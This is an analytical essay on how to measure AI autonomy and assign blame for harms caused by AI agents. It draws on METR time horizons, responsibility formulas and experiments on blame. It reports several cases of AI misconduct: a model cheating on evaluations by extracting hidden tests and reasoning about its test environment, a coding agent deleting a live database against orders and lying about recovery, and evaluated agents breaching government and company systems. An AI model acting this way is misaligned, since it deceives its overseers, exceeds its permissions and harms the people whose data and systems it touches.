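*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the agent would complete in half of its attempts. People often mistake this for a measure of autonomy.

METR first pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent on every task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. One way to write the curve is

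p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

where t is the time a person needs, p(t) is the agent's chance of success, h is the 50 per cent time horizon and β determines how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent has an 80 per cent chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour task.

METR says its time horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A long series of short tasks also does not count as one long task, so an agent that solves a thousand one-hour maths problems has not completed a thousand-hour task.

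A time horizon therefore measures capability. It doesn't change if a company requires the agent to ask before every command, so it leaves out how much autonomy the agent is permitted. The tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether the agent succeeded. An agent could pass them all without recognising that deleting an archive would harm someone.

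METR's 50 per cent time horizon can still help a company decide which tasks to give an agent, but a 50 per cent success rate is far too low for deleting archives. METR does not publish horizons for 99 per cent reliability, because estimating them accurately would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

### Three results for one model

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it submitted intermediate work that exploited the test environment to reveal the hidden tests. The estimate depended on what METR did with these attempts:

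| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest. METR did not consider any of the estimates robust, and its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

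The right way to score cheating depends on what the score is for. Counting it as failure makes sense when measuring whether the model can do the task properly. But if the aim is to measure how much autonomy the model exercised, the cheating attempts are some of the best evidence, because nobody told it to look for the hidden tests. And if a machine could deserve blame, cheating would be something to blame it for, so it would be strange to treat cheating as a sign of a lower capacity for responsibility.

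Time horizons also vary for reasons other than cheating. In January, METR (2026) changed its set of tasks, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible systematic errors in the human times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the time horizons take to double changed by less than 10 per cent. So the trend is much more reliable than any one model's horizon, but a rule about responsibility would need the horizon of the model that caused the harm.

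METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November. The full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. It asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

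These tasks come closer to the judgement that responsibility requires, though an agent can assess an argument well and still ignore it when it acts. Performance at work may also differ from performance on tests. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI systems handling much shorter tasks there than benchmarks suggest.

### Why ranks cannot simply be multiplied

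Mirsky's levels form an ordinal scale, which means their numbers show only their order. L4 is above L3, but her definitions don't make L4 twice as autonomous as L2, or make the step from L2 to L3 the same size as the step from L3 to L4. Any other numbers in the same order would work equally well.

Suppose system X has self-awareness level 1 and autonomy level 4, and system Y has self-awareness level 2 and autonomy level 3. If responsibility is the product of the two levels, X scores 4 and Y scores 6, so Y is more responsible. If we relabel autonomy level 4 as level 10 and leave the other levels alone, the order of the levels stays the same and neither system changes, but X now scores 10 and ranks above Y, which still scores 6.

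Adding the numbers does not help. X and Y both score 5 with the original labels, but X scores 11 after the relabelling. Taking the lower of the two numbers also depends on the labels. X scores 1 and Y scores 2 under either set of autonomy labels, but if someone relabels self-awareness levels 1 and 2 as 5 and 6, X scores 4 and Y scores 3. Taking the lower number means comparing a level of self-awareness with a level of autonomy, which makes sense only if there is a reason to think that level 3 on one scale matches level 3 on the other. The tier rule in *Ethically Enslaving AI* depends on such a match.

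Some comparisons stay the same however the levels on each scale are renumbered, provided their order is kept. A system that is higher on both scales remains higher on both. A rule that requires at least the second level of self-awareness and the third level of autonomy also still accepts Y and rejects X, as long as its cut-offs are renumbered with the levels. But X has more autonomy and less self-awareness than Y, so without a cut-off the ranks alone do not show which of them is more responsible.

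Doubling an agent's time horizon does not make it twice as capable, let alone twice as autonomous. Measuring autonomy by time horizon therefore does not avoid the problem, even though ten hours is twice as long as five and converting hours to minutes would not change which system had the larger product.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. He found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems than 2-minute tasks. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A combined score could use hours, the logarithm of hours or a scale of difficulty, and the choice could change how the same agents rank.

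### What each formula claims

Even with good numbers for S and A, someone would have to choose how to combine them. Two extreme cases show why the choice matters. A clean-up script can delete anything on the company's servers but has no representation of itself. A monitoring program has a detailed model of its own abilities and reasons, but it can only observe, so it can't stop the script from deleting the archive. The table scores both systems from 0 to 1 on S and A, along with a moderate agent before and after an administrator widens its permissions. The weights in the sum are arbitrary, and the threshold is 0.5 on both measures.

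| Formula | Script (S = 0, A = 1) | Monitor (S = 1, A = 0) | Moderate agent (S = 0.6, A = 0.6) | Same agent, wider permissions (S = 0.6, A = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.3S + 0.7A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.88 |
| Product, S × A | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Threshold | Not responsible | Not responsible | Responsible | Responsible |

In a weighted sum, one quality can make up for a complete lack of the other. The script then has more responsibility than the moderate agent, though it could not recognise any action as its own. The monitor gets a score of 0.3 for a deletion it did not carry out and could not prevent, which is hard to accept if the score measures blame. Formosa and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a man trapped in a pit can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later. He may understand his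 situation perfectly, but he is not responsible for what happens outside the pit.

If the score multiplies self-awareness by autonomy, an agent needs both to be responsible, and each matters more as the other increases. Greater autonomy therefore always adds to the responsibility of an agent with any self-awareness. If the score is the lower of the two values, giving the moderate agent more permissions doesn't change its responsibility. With a plain threshold, an agent needs enough of both qualities, and any excess makes no difference.

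The monitor's score also depends on whether A measures autonomy by what the monitor was permitted to do or by what it was able to do. It might have been able to warn the manager even though its instructions forbade it. A defender of the product rule could then use the second measure and give it a score above zero, just as we sometimes blame people for obeying a rule when they should have raised the alarm.

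For deciding how closely people should supervise an agent, all four formulas seem to treat self-awareness the wrong way round. An agent that recognises its limits can ask for help, so it usually needs less supervision than one that can't. A formula such as A × (1 − S) would give the script a score of 1 and the moderate agent 0.24. That formula can also be wrong, because an agent might use what it knows about its situation to evade its supervisors. METR noticed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment.

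### What a score would encourage

Developers would have reasons to influence a score that had legal or financial consequences. If a high score reduced what they owed, they could train their models to talk about themselves more convincingly and remove approval steps. If a high score brought stricter oversight or restrictions on how they could use a model, they could train it to deny being self-aware and add approval steps that nobody took seriously. Medsker and Virmani already see companies using mandatory human review to shield themselves from liability, with reviewers who lack the information, time or authority to stop anything.

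Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to show that the agent behaves at that level and no higher, and would need a new certificate after changing its tools or environment. Certification would make it harder to understate A. But they also describe an agent that can earn money only once its user clicks to approve. It would qualify for a lower level than an agent that needed no click, although the two pose similar risks.

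Another defect of a score based on exercised autonomy is that breaking rules raises it. Medsker and Virmani describe how the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin tried out a coding agent from the company Replit in 2025. On the ninth day, the agent wiped a live database with records of over 1,200 executives, despite an instruction not to touch live data and a freeze on code changes. It also falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. If an agent's autonomy is the range of actions it selects without human direction, this agent became more autonomous by ignoring its instructions.

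A person who breaks a rule may deserve more blame for that act, but breaking it does not make her more capable of responsibility. A score that counts violations as autonomy confuses blame with capacity. It would also undermine a scheme that gives agents larger roles as they prove themselves, because an agent could gain a larger role by exceeding its current one. An evaluator could avoid this by recording permitted autonomy separately from violations and listing each violation as a fault.

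But some violations are justified. Mirsky wants machines to be able to disobey intelligently, as a guide dog does when it refuses to walk in front of a car. Her examples include a warehouse robot that leaves its fenced area to remove explosive material from a fire. At L5, disobedience would mean rejecting its whole mission, which comes close to the test that Hakli and Mäkelä doubt any robot could pass. Counting unsupervised actions would not be enough, because evaluators would have to judge whether each act of disobedience was justified before deciding how it should affect the score.

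### Tiers for oversight

Levels of autonomy can still be useful. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five levels from Feng and colleagues to help companies classify the agents they build, with stricter controls for higher levels. It traces such scales back to a ten-level scale for remotely operating undersea machines, and cites the levels of driving automation as evidence that such scales can support regulation.

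These tiers avoid the ordinal-scale problem because they rely only on order. A company can require daily checks at one tier and continuous monitoring at the next without deciding whether systems in the second are twice as autonomous. Mistakes in assigning tiers are also easier to correct than mistakes in assigning blame. If the company puts its database agent one tier too high, the manager wastes some time on approvals until someone notices. Blaming wrongly could condemn a machine that was never capable of responsibility, or excuse the people who should have prevented the loss.

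Tiers are still crude, because two agents at the same level may differ in what they can access and in whether anyone can reverse their actions. A low level does not guarantee safety either, since *Defining AI Agents* warns that people may rely too heavily on agents with little autonomy. A company could keep several entries for each agent instead of one score. For the database agent, the entries might show that it can delete up to 500 records without approval, that staff can restore them for thirty days, and that it asked for help with 18 of the last 20 archives it would otherwise have misjudged. If the 18 fell to 9, the manager could require approval for every deletion again without working out how responsible the agent was.

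## Whether a machine's responsibility reduces that of people

Delvaux's first draft would have made people less liable as a robot became more autonomous, and Banteka proposed her inverted scale to prevent this. Both treat responsibility as a fixed total, so one party bears less if another bears more. If blame works the same way, any reason to blame a machine is also a reason to blame its developer less.

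### Scores that need not add up to one

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility that has no fixed total. An agent whose action did not cause an outcome scores 0. Otherwise its score is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on what the agent did.

Suppose a candidate wins a vote 11–0. Five other voters would have to switch sides before any one voter could decide the result, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. The eleven scores add up to 11/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, any of the six voters on the winning side could have changed the result alone, so each scores 1. The five on the losing side score 0, so the total is 6.

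Degrees of responsibility can also add up to less than one. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. In one model of this case, Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2, because her throw would have made the difference only if Billy had not thrown, and Billy's is 0. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out that these degrees lie between 0 and 1 but do not behave like probabilities.

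In the database example, the developer released the agent without a confirmation step, the company gave it access to the archive, and the agent issued the command. If the archive would have survived had any one of these been different, k is 0 for all three, and each scores 1. If two copies of the agent issue the command at the same moment, and either command would have been enough, each copy's score falls to 1/2. The developer and the company still score 1, so the company could not reduce its score by running more agents.

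These scores don't depend on self-awareness or autonomy. A nightly script that issued the same command would also score 1. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, which they think moral questions require, so a child who pulls a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father scores 1. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. The scores show that causal responsibility need not be divided, but showing the same for blame would take a separate argument.

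### What each party should have expected

Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility it could expect to have, given what it believed before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, knowing that only one of them has a live bullet but not which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. The child with the gun might have no blame.

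Halpern and his co-author Max Kleiman-Weiner also take into account what it would have cost to act differently. Bob is not very blameworthy for Tom's death if he could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Their formula is

blameworthiness = δ × (N − c) / N

where δ is how much more likely the action made the outcome than an alternative would have, and c is the extra cost of that alternative, or zero if it costs no more. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less cost counts as an excuse. If there are several alternatives, the one that gives the highest result determines the agent's blameworthiness.

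The formula works with any set of beliefs, so whoever applies it has to choose whose beliefs to use. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who prescribes a drug he thinks is safe without having read the warning about patients with heart conditions. They would judge him by the probabilities he would have assigned if he had read the warning.

The table applies the formula to the archive, with N set at 100. The numbers are invented. The probabilities for the developer and the company are those a careful person in their position would have used, while the agent's are its own estimates.

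| Party | Alternative | Chance of losing the archive, as it acted | Chance under the alternative | Extra cost | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Add a confirmation step | 0.40 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28 |
| Company | Limit the agent's access | 0.50 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36 |
| Agent | Ask the manager | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.90 × 1 = 0.90 |

The scores add up to 1.54. Someone who thinks the agent cannot be blameworthy can delete the bottom row without changing the other two, because each party's score depends only on its own options and expectations.

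The choice of beliefs matters much more. Suppose the developer thought a confirmation step would reduce the risk only from 0.02 to 0.01, and the company was sure the agent could not reach the archive. Judged by their own beliefs, the developer would score 0.008 and the company 0. The agent would then get nearly all the blame, only because the people had not thought about the risk.

The agent's reliability does affect the people's scores. If thorough tests had shown that it almost always asked before deleting anything, a careful developer might have put the risk at 0.03 instead of 0.40 and would deserve much less blame. But this doesn't depend on whether the agent is responsible, since a well-tested backup drive would reduce the developer's blame in the same way.

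In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Sander Beckers addresses a gap in this approach. Suppose a manager is certain that the agent will delete the archive whatever she says, so she approves the deletion even though she knows it is wrong. Her approval does not make the loss any more likely, so δ is zero and she has no blame under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula. Beckers holds an agent responsible if it caused the outcome and could have made the outcome less likely. He also holds it responsible if it could have made itself less likely to cause the outcome without making the outcome more likely. The manager is responsible under this second condition because she could have refused. His degree of responsibility is the increase in the chance of the outcome plus α times the increase in the chance of causing it, where α is a weight he leaves open. If α is 0.5, the manager's degree of responsibility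 is 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

Both approaches require probabilities that represent an agent's beliefs, and a machine could have such beliefs without representing itself. Beckers assumes that a current AI system controls any action that results from the correct operation of its program, whereas Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that any robot could meet the control condition. Beckers also treats responsibility as weaker than blame, so a machine that satisfied his definition would not necessarily be blameworthy.

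### Dividing the blame of a group

Judging each party's blame separately can leave everyone with almost none. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen who share a lake. If at least ten of them overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so his own restraint would almost certainly change nothing. His blameworthiness is therefore close to zero, although the fishermen as a group are clearly to blame.

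Friedenberg and Halpern first calculate how blameworthy the group is, based on what its members could have achieved by coordinating and how difficult coordinating would have been. Fishermen with no common language are less blameworthy than those who could easily have agreed on a limit. They then divide the group's blame using the Shapley value, a standard method from game theory. A member's share is the average amount of blame he adds when the members join the group one at a time, taken over every possible order. The shares add up to the group's total.

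Here a machine can reduce people's shares. Suppose the developer and the company could each have saved the archive alone at no cost, so the group's blameworthiness is 1. Whichever joins the group first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a share of 1/2. If the agent counts as a third member that could also have saved the archive alone, each gets 1/3. The developer's share falls by a third, although it did the same thing in both cases.

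I don't think dividing blame into shares is a good way to decide how much someone deserves. If a man walks past a drowning child he could easily have saved, he does not become a third as bad when two other people do the same. Shares may help describe how a group failed, but they do not measure how much anyone should resent its members. Dividing blame is even worse if the AI agent cannot be blameworthy, because a third of the blame then goes to something that cannot bear it, creating a responsibility gap that was not there before.

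### Compensation has to be divided

Suppose the bottle Suzy and Billy broke belonged to Ned and was worth $100, and that it took both rocks to break it. Each child then has a degree of responsibility of 1, but Ned should receive $100, not $200. Total compensation should equal the loss, so someone has to decide how much each person pays.

Chockler and Halpern note that American law often does not reduce what one wrongdoer owes just because another was also at fault. Under joint and several liability, if Suzy and Billy are both liable for Ned's $100 loss and Billy has no money, Ned can recover the whole $100 from Suzy.

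Assigning a machine a share of liability can leave victims worse off, depending on how the law divides payment. Suppose customers lose property worth €200,000, and a court assigns a third of the liability each to the developer, the company and the AI agent, which has no assets. If each party owes only its own share, the customers receive about €133,000. Under joint and several liability, they can recover the full amount from the developer or the company. The first rule can leave victims short even if everyone agrees that the people are fully to blame.

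Working out the shares is also difficult. Chockler and Halpern imagine one person dumping 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumping 100 pounds. The porch can hold 999 pounds, so it collapses. Their measure gives each person a degree of responsibility of 1/2, which seems unfair to the second. Weighting it by pounds changes the shares to 9/10 and 1/10. A developer's design decision and an agent's delete command have no common unit like the pound, so any weights would have to be based on something else, such as which party could more easily have prevented the loss.

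Reducing one party's payment does not always increase another's. In another example, a farmer's insecticide raises his neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 per cent, and a cold costs the neighbour $300. If the neighbour catches a cold, there is a one in three chance that the insecticide caused it, which suggests that the farmer should pay $100 and the neighbour should bear the other $200. A company could make a similar argument if its agent lost archives slightly more often than its clerks used to.

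### Machines as an excuse

Bryson (2020), in *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that people can use digital technology to "diffuse or obscure responsibility". She thinks that people often complicate the definition of intelligence with ideas like sentience and consciousness to evade regulation or responsibility. She defines intelligence as the capacity to do the right thing at the right time. "Artificial" means that people made the thing, so they are responsible for it by default.

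Bryson thinks machine learning does not change this. Developers choose the algorithm and the data, and decide how to test the system and when it has learned enough to be released. They can document all these decisions. She also thinks it matters little that nobody can fully explain how a trained network works. Auditors examine a company by looking for evidence that people followed the right procedures, not by asking how its employees' synapses work. Bryson suggests that the law could treat a failure to keep such evidence as negligence, and unnecessary obfuscation as a deliberate evasion of responsibility.

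Bryson also says that responsibility is not a fact of nature, and that nothing in biology or computer science determines a point at which human responsibility must end. This counts against the claim that a sufficiently autonomous machine automatically relieves its makers of responsibility. But if societies decide who is responsible, they could also decide to hold machines responsible. Her warning is then best understood as a claim about the likely effects of doing so.

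The obvious reply is that a machine can be responsible without making people any less responsible. Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü say this about roles, and the table above shows how it could work for blame. If two clerks knowingly delete the archive together, each can be fully to blame, and it is not clear why replacing one of them with a blameworthy machine should make the other less to blame.

The reply works less well when one party acts after the other. Hart and Tony Honoré discuss a man who throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken. Just as the fire is about to go out, a second man deliberately pours oil on it, and the fire burns down a forest. Hart and Honoré hold that only the second man caused the forest fire. A developer could likewise say that it made the loss possible but its agent chose to delete the archive. The more a machine resembles a responsible adult, the stronger this excuse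 becomes, so its agency might reduce the developer's responsibility even if blame has no fixed total.

Chockler and Halpern think it depends on the details. If the second man would not have started a fire without seeing the first one, both men are causes, and the first man's degree of responsibility is 1/2. More importantly, a developer has a duty to guard against what its agent might do, whereas the man with the cigarette had no particular duty to guard against people with oil. Similarly, a security company cannot excuse an unlocked door by pointing out that the burglar acted freely.

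Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that a person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if she did nothing wrong. Suppose a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The parents can reasonably ask him what happened and whether he took proper care, and it would be callous of him to dismiss the accident as nothing to do with him. If an autonomous lorry hits someone, its software engineers, testers, compliance officers and users may be answerable in the same way. Kiener therefore thinks AI leads to an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap.

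Other philosophers, including David Shoemaker, deny that the careful driver is answerable, because the accident did not reflect any judgement of his. Kiener admits that he has no conclusive argument against them. Even if he is right, many people could be answerable for a harm for which no one is to blame. But his account shows why a machine's answerability would not relieve people of theirs. If the database agent explained why it had deleted the archive, the customers could still ask the developer why there was no confirmation step.

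### Whom people hold responsible in experiments

Bryson's concern is partly that people might blame a developer or an employee less when they can blame a machine, even if blame need not be divided. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for people who work with AI.

In four studies, participants read about a team of either two people or a person and an AI system that made a mistake while processing bank loans, such as discriminating against applicants or lending irresponsibly. It was unclear which member had caused the mistake. Participants rated a human member's responsibility from 0 to 100, with some imagining they were that person and others judging someone else. The effect size, d, is the difference between the average ratings divided by how widely the ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium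 and 0.8 is large.

| Study | Participants | Person judged | AI teammate | Human teammate | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Oneself | 47.81 | 40.81 | 0.24 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in both parts | Someone else | 65.59 | 51.42 | 0.71 |
| 2, minor harm | | Someone else | 64.96 | 53.83 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 296 | Oneself | 58.85 | 48.49 | 0.52 |
| 4, others | 601 in both parts | Someone else | 64.10 | 55.08 | 0.40 |
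| 4, self | | Oneself | 55.64 | 45.30 | 0.46 |

In every comparison, participants assigned more responsibility to the person with an AI teammate than with a human one, even when they were judging themselves and had a motive to blame the machine. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to participants seeing the AI as less autonomous than a human colleague, which statistically accounted for the effect. Neither how much of a mind participants thought the AI had nor feeling that it threatened their self-worth accounted for the effect.

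The pattern is consistent across the studies, but Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister them, and all of them used imaginary mistakes in bank lending. The evidence about autonomy is weaker than the evidence for the main effect. Study 2 measured how autonomous the AI seemed to participants instead of varying its autonomy, so something else could have affected both ratings.

If people assign more responsibility to the human because they think the AI is constrained by its role and instructions, that extra responsibility could shrink or disappear as AI systems come to seem more autonomous. To test whether people treat responsibility as a fixed total, researchers would need to vary the AI's autonomy and collect separate ratings for the human, the AI and the developer, without requiring the ratings to add up to 100.

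In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) examined how people judge machines themselves. In a preregistered study, 975 people in the United States each rated 13 entities drawn at random from a set of 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including a rock, an ant, a chimpanzee and a corporation. They answered questions about each entity's ability to plan and control itself, its capacity for pleasure and pain, and its moral status. Two questions measured moral agency by asking how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome.

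Participants thought ChatGPT was about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock, but they gave a Tesla Full Self-Driving car about as much moral agency as a chimpanzee, though less than a corporation or an adult human. They generally gave higher moral ratings to systems that seemed to have more of a mind, but not always. They rated Cicero, a Meta program that plays the board game Diplomacy, highest of the AI systems for planning and self-control but relatively low for moral agency. Participants may have been thinking about the damage each system could do, since a car can kill someone, unlike a program that plays a board game.

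Ladak and colleagues worry that if people see a machine as having as much moral agency as a corporation, its developers may escape responsibility. Their study doesn't test this, because participants rated each entity separately rather than dividing responsibility for a particular accident. But they cite an earlier study in which people held crime-prediction systems more responsible when the systems were more autonomous.

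Such experiments show whom people hold responsible, but not who deserves it. In Nyilasy and colleagues' scenarios, nothing indicated that the person had caused the mistake, yet participants gave her more responsibility if her teammate was an AI. The higher rating may have been right, if working with an AI gives a person a greater duty to check its work, or it may have been unfair, if participants blamed her for a machine's error because she was a convenient person to blame. Similarly, if everyone came to blame self-driving cars as much as they blame drivers, it would not follow that a car could be blameworthy.

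### Who answered for the breaches of 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry after the company's agents entered government websites without permission. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, an unreleased model accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system, on 18 June. OpenAI said it was evaluating the model at the time and that the model did not access personal health records. The company learned of the breach in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address.

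Kwon did not blame the model. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he said the breach should not have happened and that OpenAI should have responded better. He explained that staff had thought of it as a technical situation, so they contacted their technical counterparts instead of ministers. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, they had also wanted to understand more of the facts first.

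Even someone who thinks the model deserves some blame for the breach has no reason to blame it for the delay, because people decided when and how to tell the government. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email. The company therefore had a duty that nobody else could have carried out.

He also called the breach accidental and suggested that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. If it was accidental, OpenAI did not intend it, but on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, OpenAI's blameworthiness depends on what it should have expected. If better protection might have prevented the breach, the people who ran the website may also have made a mistake. By Chockler and Halpern's measure, their mistake would add another cause without lowering OpenAI's score, although a court might reduce compensation if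 a victim had been careless.

OpenAI had more reason to expect breaches as the summer went on. In July, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then reviewed its training incidents and found the June breach. In the week before the hearing, it told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Its response had clearly improved, but a breach that follows several others is much harder to excuse as unforeseeable.

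The Hugging Face attack also shows why the number of machines involved should not dilute a person's responsibility. METR, which investigated the attack, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. If we assume for simplicity that any one of the 700 could have succeeded alone, each agent's degree of responsibility would be 1/700. But if the attack could not have happened without OpenAI's decision to run the evaluation as it did, that decision would have a degree of 1 however many agents took part.

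Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no similar breaches of Australian government websites by its own models. In July, however, it had disclosed that its models breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Blaming a misconfiguration implies that somebody configured the evaluations badly, but it doesn't identify who did so or who should have checked them.

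Kwon accepted responsibility on OpenAI's behalf, but his apology also leaves open which employees decided to wait. A company that wants to regain a government's trust has an interest in apologising, so the apology is not strong evidence of how much blame OpenAI deserves. The Australian government is still considering whether the breach broke the law and whether to make companies report such incidents. OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome a reporting requirement. Such a law could specify who must notify whom, and how quickly, without anyone having to decide whether the agent was to blame.
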